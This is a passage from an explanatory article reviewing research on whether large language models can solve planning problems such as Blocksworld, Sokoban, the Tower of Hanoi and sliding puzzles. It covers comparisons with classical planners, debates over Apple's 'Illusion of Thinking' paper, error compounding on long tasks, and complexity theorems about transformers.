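DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu, and chance affects scores based on single attempts. For instance, Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld problems under random names than under ordinary ones, though the random names probably didn't help. But the rise from 0 to 245 is too large to be due to chance.

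The effect of renaming has also shrunk. Renaming reduced the number of problems solved by 100 percent for GPT-4.1, 41 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 26 percent for GPT-5 and 6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Random names do not hide a domain completely. A grid on which an agent pushes objects toward marked squares still looks like Sokoban, whatever its parts are called. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it regularly recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport under random names, but never the other four domains. Its memory of similar problems may have helped in the domains it recognized. But recognition does not seem to explain why its overall score dropped so little, because the drop was no larger in the domains it did not recognize. It solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the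 others.

The language models needed far more computation than the planners to get these results. The planners ran on one processor core and, when they could solve a problem, typically did so within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run. A classical planner is still the better choice for anyone who has a problem in PDDL and wants a plan with little computation. But the early tests had called into question whether language models could find plans, which is a separate matter from how much computation they use.

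### Scores and the difficulty of the domains

The scores for each domain only partly fit the idea that computational hardness caused the remaining failures. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with the best planner overall on problems that use ordinary names.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 |
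| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic (elevator) | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner (collecting and using tools) | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 30 |

Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and it was difficult for every system. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as badly on Rovers, where finding some plan is easy. It solved 15 fewer problems than Scorpion Maidu in Rovers, compared with 7 fewer in Sokoban. Its next-largest gap was in Miconic, which is easier still. The elevator can carry passengers to their floors one at a time, so the planner never has to search. All three classical planners solved all 45 Miconic problems.

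These problems can be very large, with up to 470 passengers in Miconic and plans of more than a thousand steps in Rovers. A model that writes out every action has to keep track of a long list without a mistake. Models can sometimes do this, as when GPT-5 found a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and then rebuilt the stacks. It had evidently learned this simple, efficient procedure, but it still failed 11 of the 45 problems.

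Classical planners fail in easy domains too. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path, picks up tools, and needs a new one for each nut at the end. The sensible plan is to pick up every tool on the way. The planner LAMA solved only 15 of these problems, probably because its estimates of the distance to the goal ignore that tools get used up, so one tool looks like enough. Two other planners in the comparison did much better and GPT-5 solved every problem, so LAMA's failures come from its way of searching and don't show that computers cannot solve Spanner.

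### Tests of late-2026 models

Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested newer models on 4-by-4 sliding-tile puzzles, a different domain that has an efficient solution method. Some puzzles had one to three fixed obstacles, and the shortest solutions had 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. Each model had to give its full list of moves in one response, without tools or feedback.

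OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each solved the puzzle in all 960 attempts. They also succeeded in all 240 attempts at a second set of puzzles, whose shortest solutions had 50 or 60 moves. Their plans were often longer than necessary. Among weaker models, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84 percent of the first set and 64 percent of the second, while Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 56 and 12 percent. When a weaker model failed, it usually made only legal moves but did not reach the goal.

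Cheng and Ling chose puzzles with a known shortest solution in which every move brings some tile closer to its place. Other sliding puzzles require moving tiles away from their places first, and may be harder for the models. Even so, the three strongest models produced valid plans in all 3,600 attempts, which would have been very unlikely if language models in general could not track a changing state.

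Recently published papers can test older models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) appeared in the same month as Cheng and Ling's paper, but evaluated Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, before o1-preview. Debnath and colleagues also used a model from 2024. Their experiment helps show that names can affect performance, but its scores are little evidence of what models could do in late 2026.

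### What removed the failures

Several changes made language models, or systems that contain them, better at planning. Each gives some evidence about what had been wrong.

#### Training on plans

After Valmeekam and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, it solved 122 of 600 test problems, up from 6. They concluded that this kind of training had limited value, since the model still failed about four problems in five. But the training did not change the network's design, so the earlier score of 1 percent had not been that design's limit. In the first version of their paper, from February 2023, they had already written that they saw no reason in principle why a transformer trained directly on action sequences could not predict plans accurately.

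A finished plan shows the right moves, but not how to notice and correct a wrong one. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a training method that focuses on correction, and includes Blocksworld problems with 3 to 12 blocks. It attributes earlier failures to models losing track of the state and being unable to recover from a bad move. Both causes are plausible for a model that writes its answer straight through, because it has no chance to go back.

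#### Training to reason

The largest improvements on Blocksworld came with reasoning models, first o1-preview and then GPT-5, though other differences from their predecessors may have contributed.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a closer comparison, using open models and 300 puzzles. QwQ-32B did well on both ordinary and Mystery Blocksworld, typically writing 15,000 to 20,000 tokens for each Mystery puzzle it solved. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, solved 81 percent of the ordinary puzzles but only 8 percent of the Mystery ones. Both models have 32 billion parameters and started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, so their architecture cannot explain why only one of them handles the renaming. The difference must come from their later training and how they use their reasoning tokens.

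#### External checkers

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group built PlanBench, has long argued that language models should propose plans and leave the checking to other programs. In his LLM-Modulo approach, a model proposes a plan and a checker such as VAL looks for mistakes. If the checker finds one, such as an action whose condition does not hold, it reports the mistake to the model, which tries again. The system outputs only plans that pass the check.

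Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of feedback on problems it had failed. It repaired 41 of 50 Blocksworld plans and 35 of 50 Logistics plans, after three or four rounds on average, but only 5 of 50 Mystery Blocksworld plans. They report that feedback also raised o1-preview's score on 110 larger Blocksworld problems from about 24 percent to 98 percent within seven rounds. On Sokoban, its score rose from 13 to 44 percent.

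The checker never supplies a plan, and it does very little computation. If its feedback can raise the success rate from 24 to 98 percent, most of the failures were mistakes that the model could correct once they were pointed out. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempts alone, since the experiment did not test retries without feedback. The method also depends on the model's first suggestions being reasonable. On the larger Blocksworld problems, o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1-preview, rose only from 1 to 10 percent.

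#### Writing programs instead of plans

A model can also write a program that helps find the plan. In earlier work, Corrêa and colleagues had models write heuristics in Python. A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal, so that a search can try promising states first. The model writes it once for a whole domain, and a classical planner uses it on each problem. The planner still checks every action against the rules, so an error in the estimate may slow the search but cannot produce an invalid plan.

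*LeanPlan* (2026) applies the idea to finding shortest plans. It combines heuristics written by a model with proofs that they are admissible, meaning they never overestimate the remaining distance. Standard search methods can then guarantee a shortest plan. The model contributes knowledge about the domain, and an ordinary program does the long, exact work that models often get wrong. The problem is unchanged, so its complexity did not cause the failures that disappear this way.

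### Robustness and guarantees

Kambhampati and his colleagues accept that reasoning models plan much better than earlier models, but object that a high score does not make them reliable. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that o1-preview did worse on longer problems and invented plans for impossible ones. They argue that nobody should use such a system where a wrong plan could do serious or irreversible harm, because it cannot guarantee a correct plan and users cannot inspect how it reached its answer.

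The evidence about longer problems is now dated. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 Blocksworld problems from a set that includes problems with far more than the 20 blocks on which o1-preview failed. Better models still make mistakes on easy problems, but at greater lengths than earlier models did, and a user cannot tell in advance at what length the mistakes will begin.

Planning researchers distinguish between soundness, meaning that every plan a system returns is valid, and completeness, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists. A language model on its own guarantees neither, however new it is. Adding a checker makes the system sound, because the checker rejects invalid plans. The system still isn't complete, so if the model keeps failing, the user doesn't know whether a plan exists. A classical planner can in principle settle this by searching every possibility, but it often runs out of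 time first, as Scorpion Maidu did on 126 of the 360 problems.

Some abilities may also improve more slowly than others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds. A statistical analysis suggested that the answers reflected two separate abilities. The first, judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, working out which facts can ever become true and which must become true on the way to the goal, hardly improved. Eight of the models could use files to record a search, including its dead ends, but having these files didn't raise overall accuracy for seven of them.

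A planner needs the second ability to recognize an impossible task, so this result fits o1-preview's failures in 2024. In general, determining whether a fact can ever become true is as hard as determining whether a plan exists. But the benchmark's answers came from programs, so ordinary computation could answer these questions. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for the much larger models that now do best on planning tests.

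## Why do models fail on longer puzzles that are easy to compute?

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nine of the 45 elevator problems in Miconic, which need no search. Failures on long but simple tasks are common. In the best-known report of them, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles in increasing sizes and found that the models almost never succeeded beyond a certain size. They suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and Sikka and Sikka drew on the paper for their argument about a ceiling.

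### Apple's experiment

Two of the puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing with actors and agents. Another, Blocks World, was a version of Blocksworld with room for only three stacks. Checker Jumping starts with a row of red checkers on the left and blue checkers on the right, with one empty space between them. The goal is to swap the two colors. Checkers move only forward, by sliding into the empty space or by jumping into it over one checker of the other color. With n checkers of each color, the swap takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 moves for four of each.

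Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They analyzed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, let Claude and DeepSeek write up to 64,000 tokens, and allowed no tools. A simulator replayed every answer. A plan passed if it reached the goal without any illegal moves, even if it took more moves than necessary.

On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as their reasoning counterparts or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds of model scored close to zero on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at about eight disks, which takes 255. It also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 trips, and typically broke a rule around the fourth trip.

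Two other results surprised the researchers. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model broke down, the model began to write fewer reasoning tokens, although it was usually far below its token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini. And when the researchers included a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still broke down at about the same sizes.

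### How much computation the puzzles need

None of these puzzles needs much computation at the sizes where the models began to fail. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has 3⁸, or 6,561, legal arrangements, and a short rule gives every move without search. The checkers puzzle with four checkers of each color has 630 arrangements, and the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs has at most 128 states.

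Blocks World with three stacks also has a simple method. The solver first empties the stack where the goal tower belongs, then builds the tower from the bottom up, each time moving whatever covers the next block onto the other spare stack. This always works, and the number of moves grows no faster than the square of the number of blocks. However, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) points out that the prompt asked for the fewest moves. A model that followed this instruction was attempting optimal planning, which is NP-hard in ordinary Blocksworld, although the simulator would have accepted any valid plan.

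Models got through a hundred moves of a Hanoi puzzle but failed an 11-trip river crossing with a far smaller search space, so their failures did not follow the difficulty of the puzzles either. Shojaee and colleagues noticed this and suggest that models saw few larger river crossings in training because these are rare on the web. They also warn that computational complexity alone does not predict what is hard for a language model.

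The falling token counts are also hard to explain by a computational barrier. A program that hits such a barrier uses up its time or memory, but these models stopped well below their token limit. That looks more like behavior learned in training.

### Impossible crossings and very long answers

Lawsen's comment appeared in the same month as Apple's paper, and he credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The comment's most damaging point was that models had scored zero on river crossing puzzles that have no solution. Apple had used a boat for three in every puzzle with more than three pairs, but a boat of that size cannot get six or more pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs from their revised version, and replied that most models had failed from three pairs onward, where a solution exists.

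In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossings, ten times each. It reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This needs about 200 trips, but the trips can follow a simple repeating pattern: two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so no actor ever leaves their own agent. Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, which can carry at most three pairs across. The three-pair failure was therefore specific to the models Apple had tested. Gemini's hardest case was five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of trips work. Even that puzzle has at most 2,048 states, since each of the ten people and the boat can be on either bank.

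Lawsen also argued that some Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write out. One move takes about 10 tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 available. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed everything above 12 disks. The token limit cannot explain failures at eight disks, where the answer takes about 2,600 tokens.

Lawsen grants that the models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but a model that stops early would leave a list of correct moves, and Apple's simulator found wrong ones. The first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 moves with ten disks, which take 1,023 moves to solve.

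Dellibarda Varela and colleagues avoided the need for one long answer by asking for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, with each request starting where the last answer ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed on puzzles with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

The models did much better when Lawsen asked several of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a function that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were very accurate and needed fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about how a model reasons. The objection is fair, but it doesn't bear on whether the task is too hard to compute, because anyone who runs the program gets the whole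 solution.

These replies do not explain the early mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi. The randomness in how language models usually pick tokens is not the main cause. When Shojaee and colleagues turned it off for DeepSeek-R1, the model broke down at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it had solved 18 percent of its attempts at eight disks and broken down at nine.

### How small errors compound

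A model can fail a long puzzle even if its method is correct and it rarely makes a mistake. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and it never corrects one. It then gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps 37 percent of the time and 500 steps 0.7 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent accuracy, those figures rise to 90 percent and 61 percent.

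For the Tower of Hanoi, the same formula gives these chances of a perfect solution:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. When success is plotted against the number of disks, a model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time seems to reach a sudden limit between six and nine disks, even though no single move has become harder.

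*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's horizon as the number of steps at which its chance of success drops to some level s. If the model has probability p of getting each step right, the horizon is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50 percent chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 percent, so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can handle tasks about ten times as long. On the Tower of Hanoi, tasks ten times as long have only about three more disks, so a chart that measures puzzle size in disks makes a large gain in reliability look small.

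Compounding error is also an old argument for a permanent limit. *Faith and Fate* (2023) proved that, if a model makes independent errors on small multiplications, its chance of getting a long multiplication right approaches zero as the numbers grow. The same is true of any process with a fixed error rate and no correction, including a person copying digits by hand. The proof doesn't establish how long a task must be before failure becomes likely, and it doesn't apply to a system that catches its mistakes.

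### Errors that depend on one another

The formula pⁿ is a useful first approximation, but it assumes a constant error rate, which real models don't have. If the rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks. In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. With eight disks, it made a mistake about every 45 moves. At that rate it would have solved the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but it almost always solved it, so its error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles.

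*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing on even simpler tasks. In one, the model replaces every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, so no position depends on any other. The independent-error formula failed on all 19 curves fitted for different models and tasks, including addition. Accuracy stayed almost perfect on short strings and then fell faster than the formula allows. The drop came at lengths between 7 and 344 steps, and the models can read 100,000 tokens or more, so they were not running out of room.

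*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes a possible mechanism. At each step, a transformer assigns a weight to every earlier token, an operation called attention. In a long text made of a few similar symbols, many of these weights are slightly wrong, and the small errors add up. The output stays correct until the total error crosses a threshold. From this mechanism, Raju and Netrapalli derived a formula with two adjustable numbers, one for the noise per token and one for the number of plausible wrong answers. They compared it with results from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks, using 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case.

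The two groups disagree about very long tasks, where Raju and Netrapalli's formula predicts a slower decline than Hou and colleagues' curves show. Hou and colleagues also regard the mechanism as an open question. But both groups found that accuracy stayed high as tasks grew longer and then fell steeply, even though the tasks required no search. A sudden collapse like the one Apple reported is therefore poor evidence that a puzzle has become too hard to compute.

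### Long tasks with the plan supplied

To find the cause of such failures, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that was difficult only because of its length. They gave the model a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The model did not have to plan or know anything beyond the prompt. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake.

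The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at the hundredth step. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. A language model learns to continue a text in the way that fits it best, and the best fit for a text full of mistakes may be more mistakes. Qwen3 models trained to reason did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

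Reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single response with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not add four. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, added more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

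They read Apple's result in the same way. On this reading, the models had a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi, since they followed it for dozens of moves, and then made a mistake in carrying it out. This would explain why putting the procedure in the prompt did not help with that puzzle. Checker Jumping is less clear, because the procedure Apple supplied was a search that involved trying every legal move and backing up from dead ends. A model that followed it still had to find the solution, so failures there may come from the search as well as from the length.

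Newer models can solve harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi before they start to fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weaker models began to fail at its third difficulty level, while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still performed well at the fourth. On a puzzle about measuring water by pouring it between jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level, and every model failed the fifth.

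### A million moves without an error

If length is the only obstacle, a system that catches mistakes as they happen should be able to go on almost indefinitely. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. In each request, they gave the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. An ordinary program passed the new position on to the next request.

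For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose that the model is right with probability p and that all its wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins a vote with a lead of k with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. A million-move solution then has about a one in a thousand chance of containing an error. Without voting, a perfect solution would be practically impossible. Voting requires only modest extra computation, because the lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of moves.

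The system solved the puzzle without error. Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake, and it rarely did. In two trial runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong both times. A few positions did lead to repeated errors, and one needed 18 rounds. To reduce repeated errors, the system threw away answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong.

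GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, which suggests that the larger puzzles in Apple's tests were harder because of the accumulated text, not the moves themselves. *LEAD* (2026) isolates moves in the same way to study Checker Jumping and the Tower of Hanoi, giving the model only the strategy and the current state at each step.

Meyerson and colleagues' result covers only execution. People supplied the strategy and decided what counted as one step, so the model never had to work out a plan. But the result shows that a system built on a weak language model can solve puzzles longer than those on which much stronger models had failed. Length caused that failure, and a simple form of error correction removed it.

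### Counting squares in a corridor

A puzzle's name can make a failure look more fundamental than it is. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, but *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that requires almost no decisions. Each puzzle is a straight corridor with a worker at one end, a goal at the other and a single box between them. The worker has to keep walking toward the goal, pushing the box, so the solution is one direction repeated the right number of times.

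They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open model GPT-oss-120B on corridors 5 to 100 squares long, turned in four directions. Accuracy fell in corridors that needed more than about 25 moves and came close to zero in long ones. Unlike the models Apple tested, which had reduced their effort, these models wrote more reasoning tokens as the corridors grew. In long corridors, they often repeated the same thought until they reached the token limit.

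Monti and colleagues attribute most of the errors to counting. The map is a string of nearly identical symbols, and a model that miscounts them pushes the box too far or not far enough. Their second experiment supports this. GPT-5-mini described the corridor in PDDL, and a classical planner did all the searching. This helped only a little. The planner rejected the description as faulty in just 7 of 320 trials, but the model often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong problem. Search could not have caused these failures, because the model had lost track of the state before the planner started.

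Monti and colleagues conclude that the models have architectural limitations that longer reasoning may not overcome. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since they neither trained a model to count nor changed a model's design. They mention that vertical corridors were harder, probably because of the line breaks, and that numbering the rows and columns might help. If so, writing the same puzzle differently would remove some of the failures.

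### Search on a small board

The clearest case of weak search comes from the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle on a 3-by-3 board. It has 181,440 solvable arrangements, and none needs more than 31 moves. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four models without tools on 50 of these arrangements. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30 percent on its first attempt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle. Length does not explain these failures well, because some models did as well on medium-length puzzles as on the shortest ones. The weaker models failed most often by making an illegal move, which means they had lost track of where the tiles were.

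GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68 percent when the researchers let it continue from its last valid position up to three times, told it what had gone wrong, and revealed how many moves the shortest solution would take. Each puzzle it solved took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens.

Schepanowski and Ling then tried to remove state tracking from the task. For each move, they showed the model the current board and a list of legal moves, and asked it to choose one. A program made the move and sent back the new board. None of the models solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the run, and GPT-5-mini mostly wandered until it reached the 50-move limit.

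A similar procedure solved a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi, but there the prompt included a strategy that determines the next move from the current position. The 8-puzzle prompt contained no such rule, so the model had to look ahead to choose well. It had to do this again at every request because it saw only its previous move, not its earlier reasoning, and it could not tell when it had returned to an earlier position. The zero score therefore reflects both weak search and a setup that erased the model's memory. GPT-5-Thinking had done better when it planned the whole solution in one response.

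An ordinary computer can easily search all 181,440 arrangements, so this was not a computational barrier either. The strongest models of 2026 solved all the larger 4-by-4 puzzles in Cheng and Ling's tests.

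## What do theorems about transformers rule out?

Different training, more reasoning tokens or an outside program can remove most of the failures in these tests. Some researchers instead argue for a permanent limit using proofs about what a transformer can compute if it has to answer immediately. The proofs are sound, but people often apply them to systems that write thousands of tokens before answering.

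### What a single pass can compute

Theorists compare one pass through a transformer to a circuit, which is a loop-free network of simple gates. Each gate computes a new bit from its input bits. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to running time if all the gates work in parallel.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their size grows at most polynomially as the input gets longer. There is one circuit for each input length, and each gate computes NOT, AND, OR or majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

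*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why a single pass stays inside TC0. In each layer, every position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions and puts the result through a small network, and all positions can do this at the same time. To prove the bound, theorists replace each operation with a small circuit of constant depth, using majority gates for the averages, and connect the circuits layer by layer. The total depth is constant because the number of layers does not depend on the input. The proof assumes that the transformer's numbers have limited precision, with the number of bits growing only as the logarithm of the input length.

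TC0 contains some useful problems, including integer multiplication, division and sorting, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, list several that very probably lie outside it:

- Following a machine with a fixed number of states as it reads a long string of symbols.
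- Deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a path from one point to another.
- Solving systems of linear equations.

A shell game with five cups is an example of the first task. Given a list of swaps, the model must name the cup that hides the ball at the end. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time, but a network of constant depth has too few sequential steps to do this if the list is long enough. The second task is planning in its simplest form, with every state and possible move written out in the prompt. *Let Me Think!* (2025) also concludes that a transformer probably cannot solve it directly.

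These limits depend on the assumption that TC0 is smaller than P. Nobody has proved this, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. The limits also concern inputs that grow without bound. In the shell game, a network can combine neighboring swaps in pairs at each layer, halving the list each time, so twenty layers could in principle handle a million swaps.

Checking a Blocksworld plan resembles the shell game but is easier, because each action makes certain facts true or false regardless of what came before. Whether the red block is clear before step 50 depends only on the last earlier action that changed this fact. A circuit can find that action for all steps at once, so the task is in TC0. The bound therefore does not explain why language models lose track of blocks.

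Taking a vote among many direct answers does not get around the bound, because counting the votes adds only a little depth. The extra computation has to be sequential. *Let Me Think!* argues that one long chain of reasoning can do as much as exponentially many short ones.

### What reasoning tokens add

When a transformer writes a token and reads it back, the result of one pass becomes an input to the next. The number of sequential steps then grows with the number of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds for an input of length n:

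| Reasoning tokens | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Sorting a list |
| Proportional to log n | Little more, if anything | None known |
| Proportional to n | Any task of following a machine with a fixed number of states | The shell game |
| Proportional to n² | Some problems that need a search | Finding out whether a path exists |
| Any polynomial of n | Exactly the problems in P | Working out the output of any given circuit |

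For the last row, they proved that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine with one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction in which its head moves. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all the earlier movements to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote. A transformer can therefore carry out any polynomial-time computation with a polynomial number of tokens. Conversely, each pass of the transformer takes polynomial time, so an ordinary computer can carry out a polynomial number of passes in polynomial time.

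It follows that some transformer can write a valid plan for every solvable Blocksworld problem, using a number of tokens polynomial in the number of blocks. If P differs from NP, no transformer can find the shortest plan for all of them within a polynomial number of tokens. But no polynomial-time computer can solve a problem that transformers can't solve with polynomially many reasoning tokens. With no limit on tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, including one that solves the general planning problem in exponential time.

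The proof idealizes the transformer. It slightly changes how the network rescales its internal numbers, simplifies attention, and lets the text grow without limit, whereas real models have a maximum length. The conclusion does not depend on all of these details. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result for transformers whose numbers have constant precision. With T reasoning tokens, such a transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates.

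The number of tokens can still be a serious obstacle. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of passes through a large network may be impractical. If a search takes n² tokens, an input of length 1,000 takes a million. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves that for some tasks the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input's length, assuming that each new token can draw on only a small, fixed amount of information from the earlier text. In its experiments, the best reasoning models often used far more tokens than this minimum.

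### Function composition and multiplication

Two studies that predate the first reasoning models supplied much of the evidence for hard limits. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, or applying one function to the result of another. In its example, a prompt names the mother of each of n people, gives each mother's profession, and asks for the profession of John's mother.

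"On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture" proves that a single transformer layer cannot reliably answer questions like "What is the profession of John's mother?" if the text covers enough people. The proof imagines three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows each woman's profession, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Since Faye does not know which woman is John's mother, her message has to give the professions of all n women, which takes n log₂ n bits if there are n possible professions. In a transformer layer, attention carries the messages, and it condenses Faye's part of the text into a few numbers. With H attention units, d numbers per unit and p bits of precision, only H(d + 1)p bits get through. If this is less than n log₂ n, the layer must answer some questions wrongly.

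For a single layer with 32 attention units, 128 numbers per unit and 16 bits of precision, the limit is 66,048 bits, so errors become unavoidable above about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 17 percent on random lists. But the theorem does not apply to models with more than one layer, and modern language models have dozens. With two layers, the first can look up a person's mother and the second can look up the mother's profession.

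Peng and colleagues also considered a chain of many functions, such as asking for someone's mother's mother's mother. They proved that if the chain is long enough, a single layer needs a number of reasoning tokens that grows at least as fast as the square root of n. The obvious method, writing down each person in turn, already uses at least that many.

For transformers with several layers, Peng and colleagues pointed out that a single pass needs only a logarithmic amount of memory, so it cannot solve certain problems, including finding a path through a network, unless a widely accepted conjecture about memory is false. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reports that Peng and other colleagues proved a limit for multilayer transformers in December 2024 without relying on such conjectures. That result also concerns models with a fixed number of layers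 that answer directly. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite it among the proofs that reasoning tokens make transformers strictly more powerful.

In the other study, *Faith and Fate*, Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on tasks that combine many small steps. In early 2023, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59 percent of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4 percent of the time. They also gave it versions of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10 percent of those with four of each, and none with five of each.

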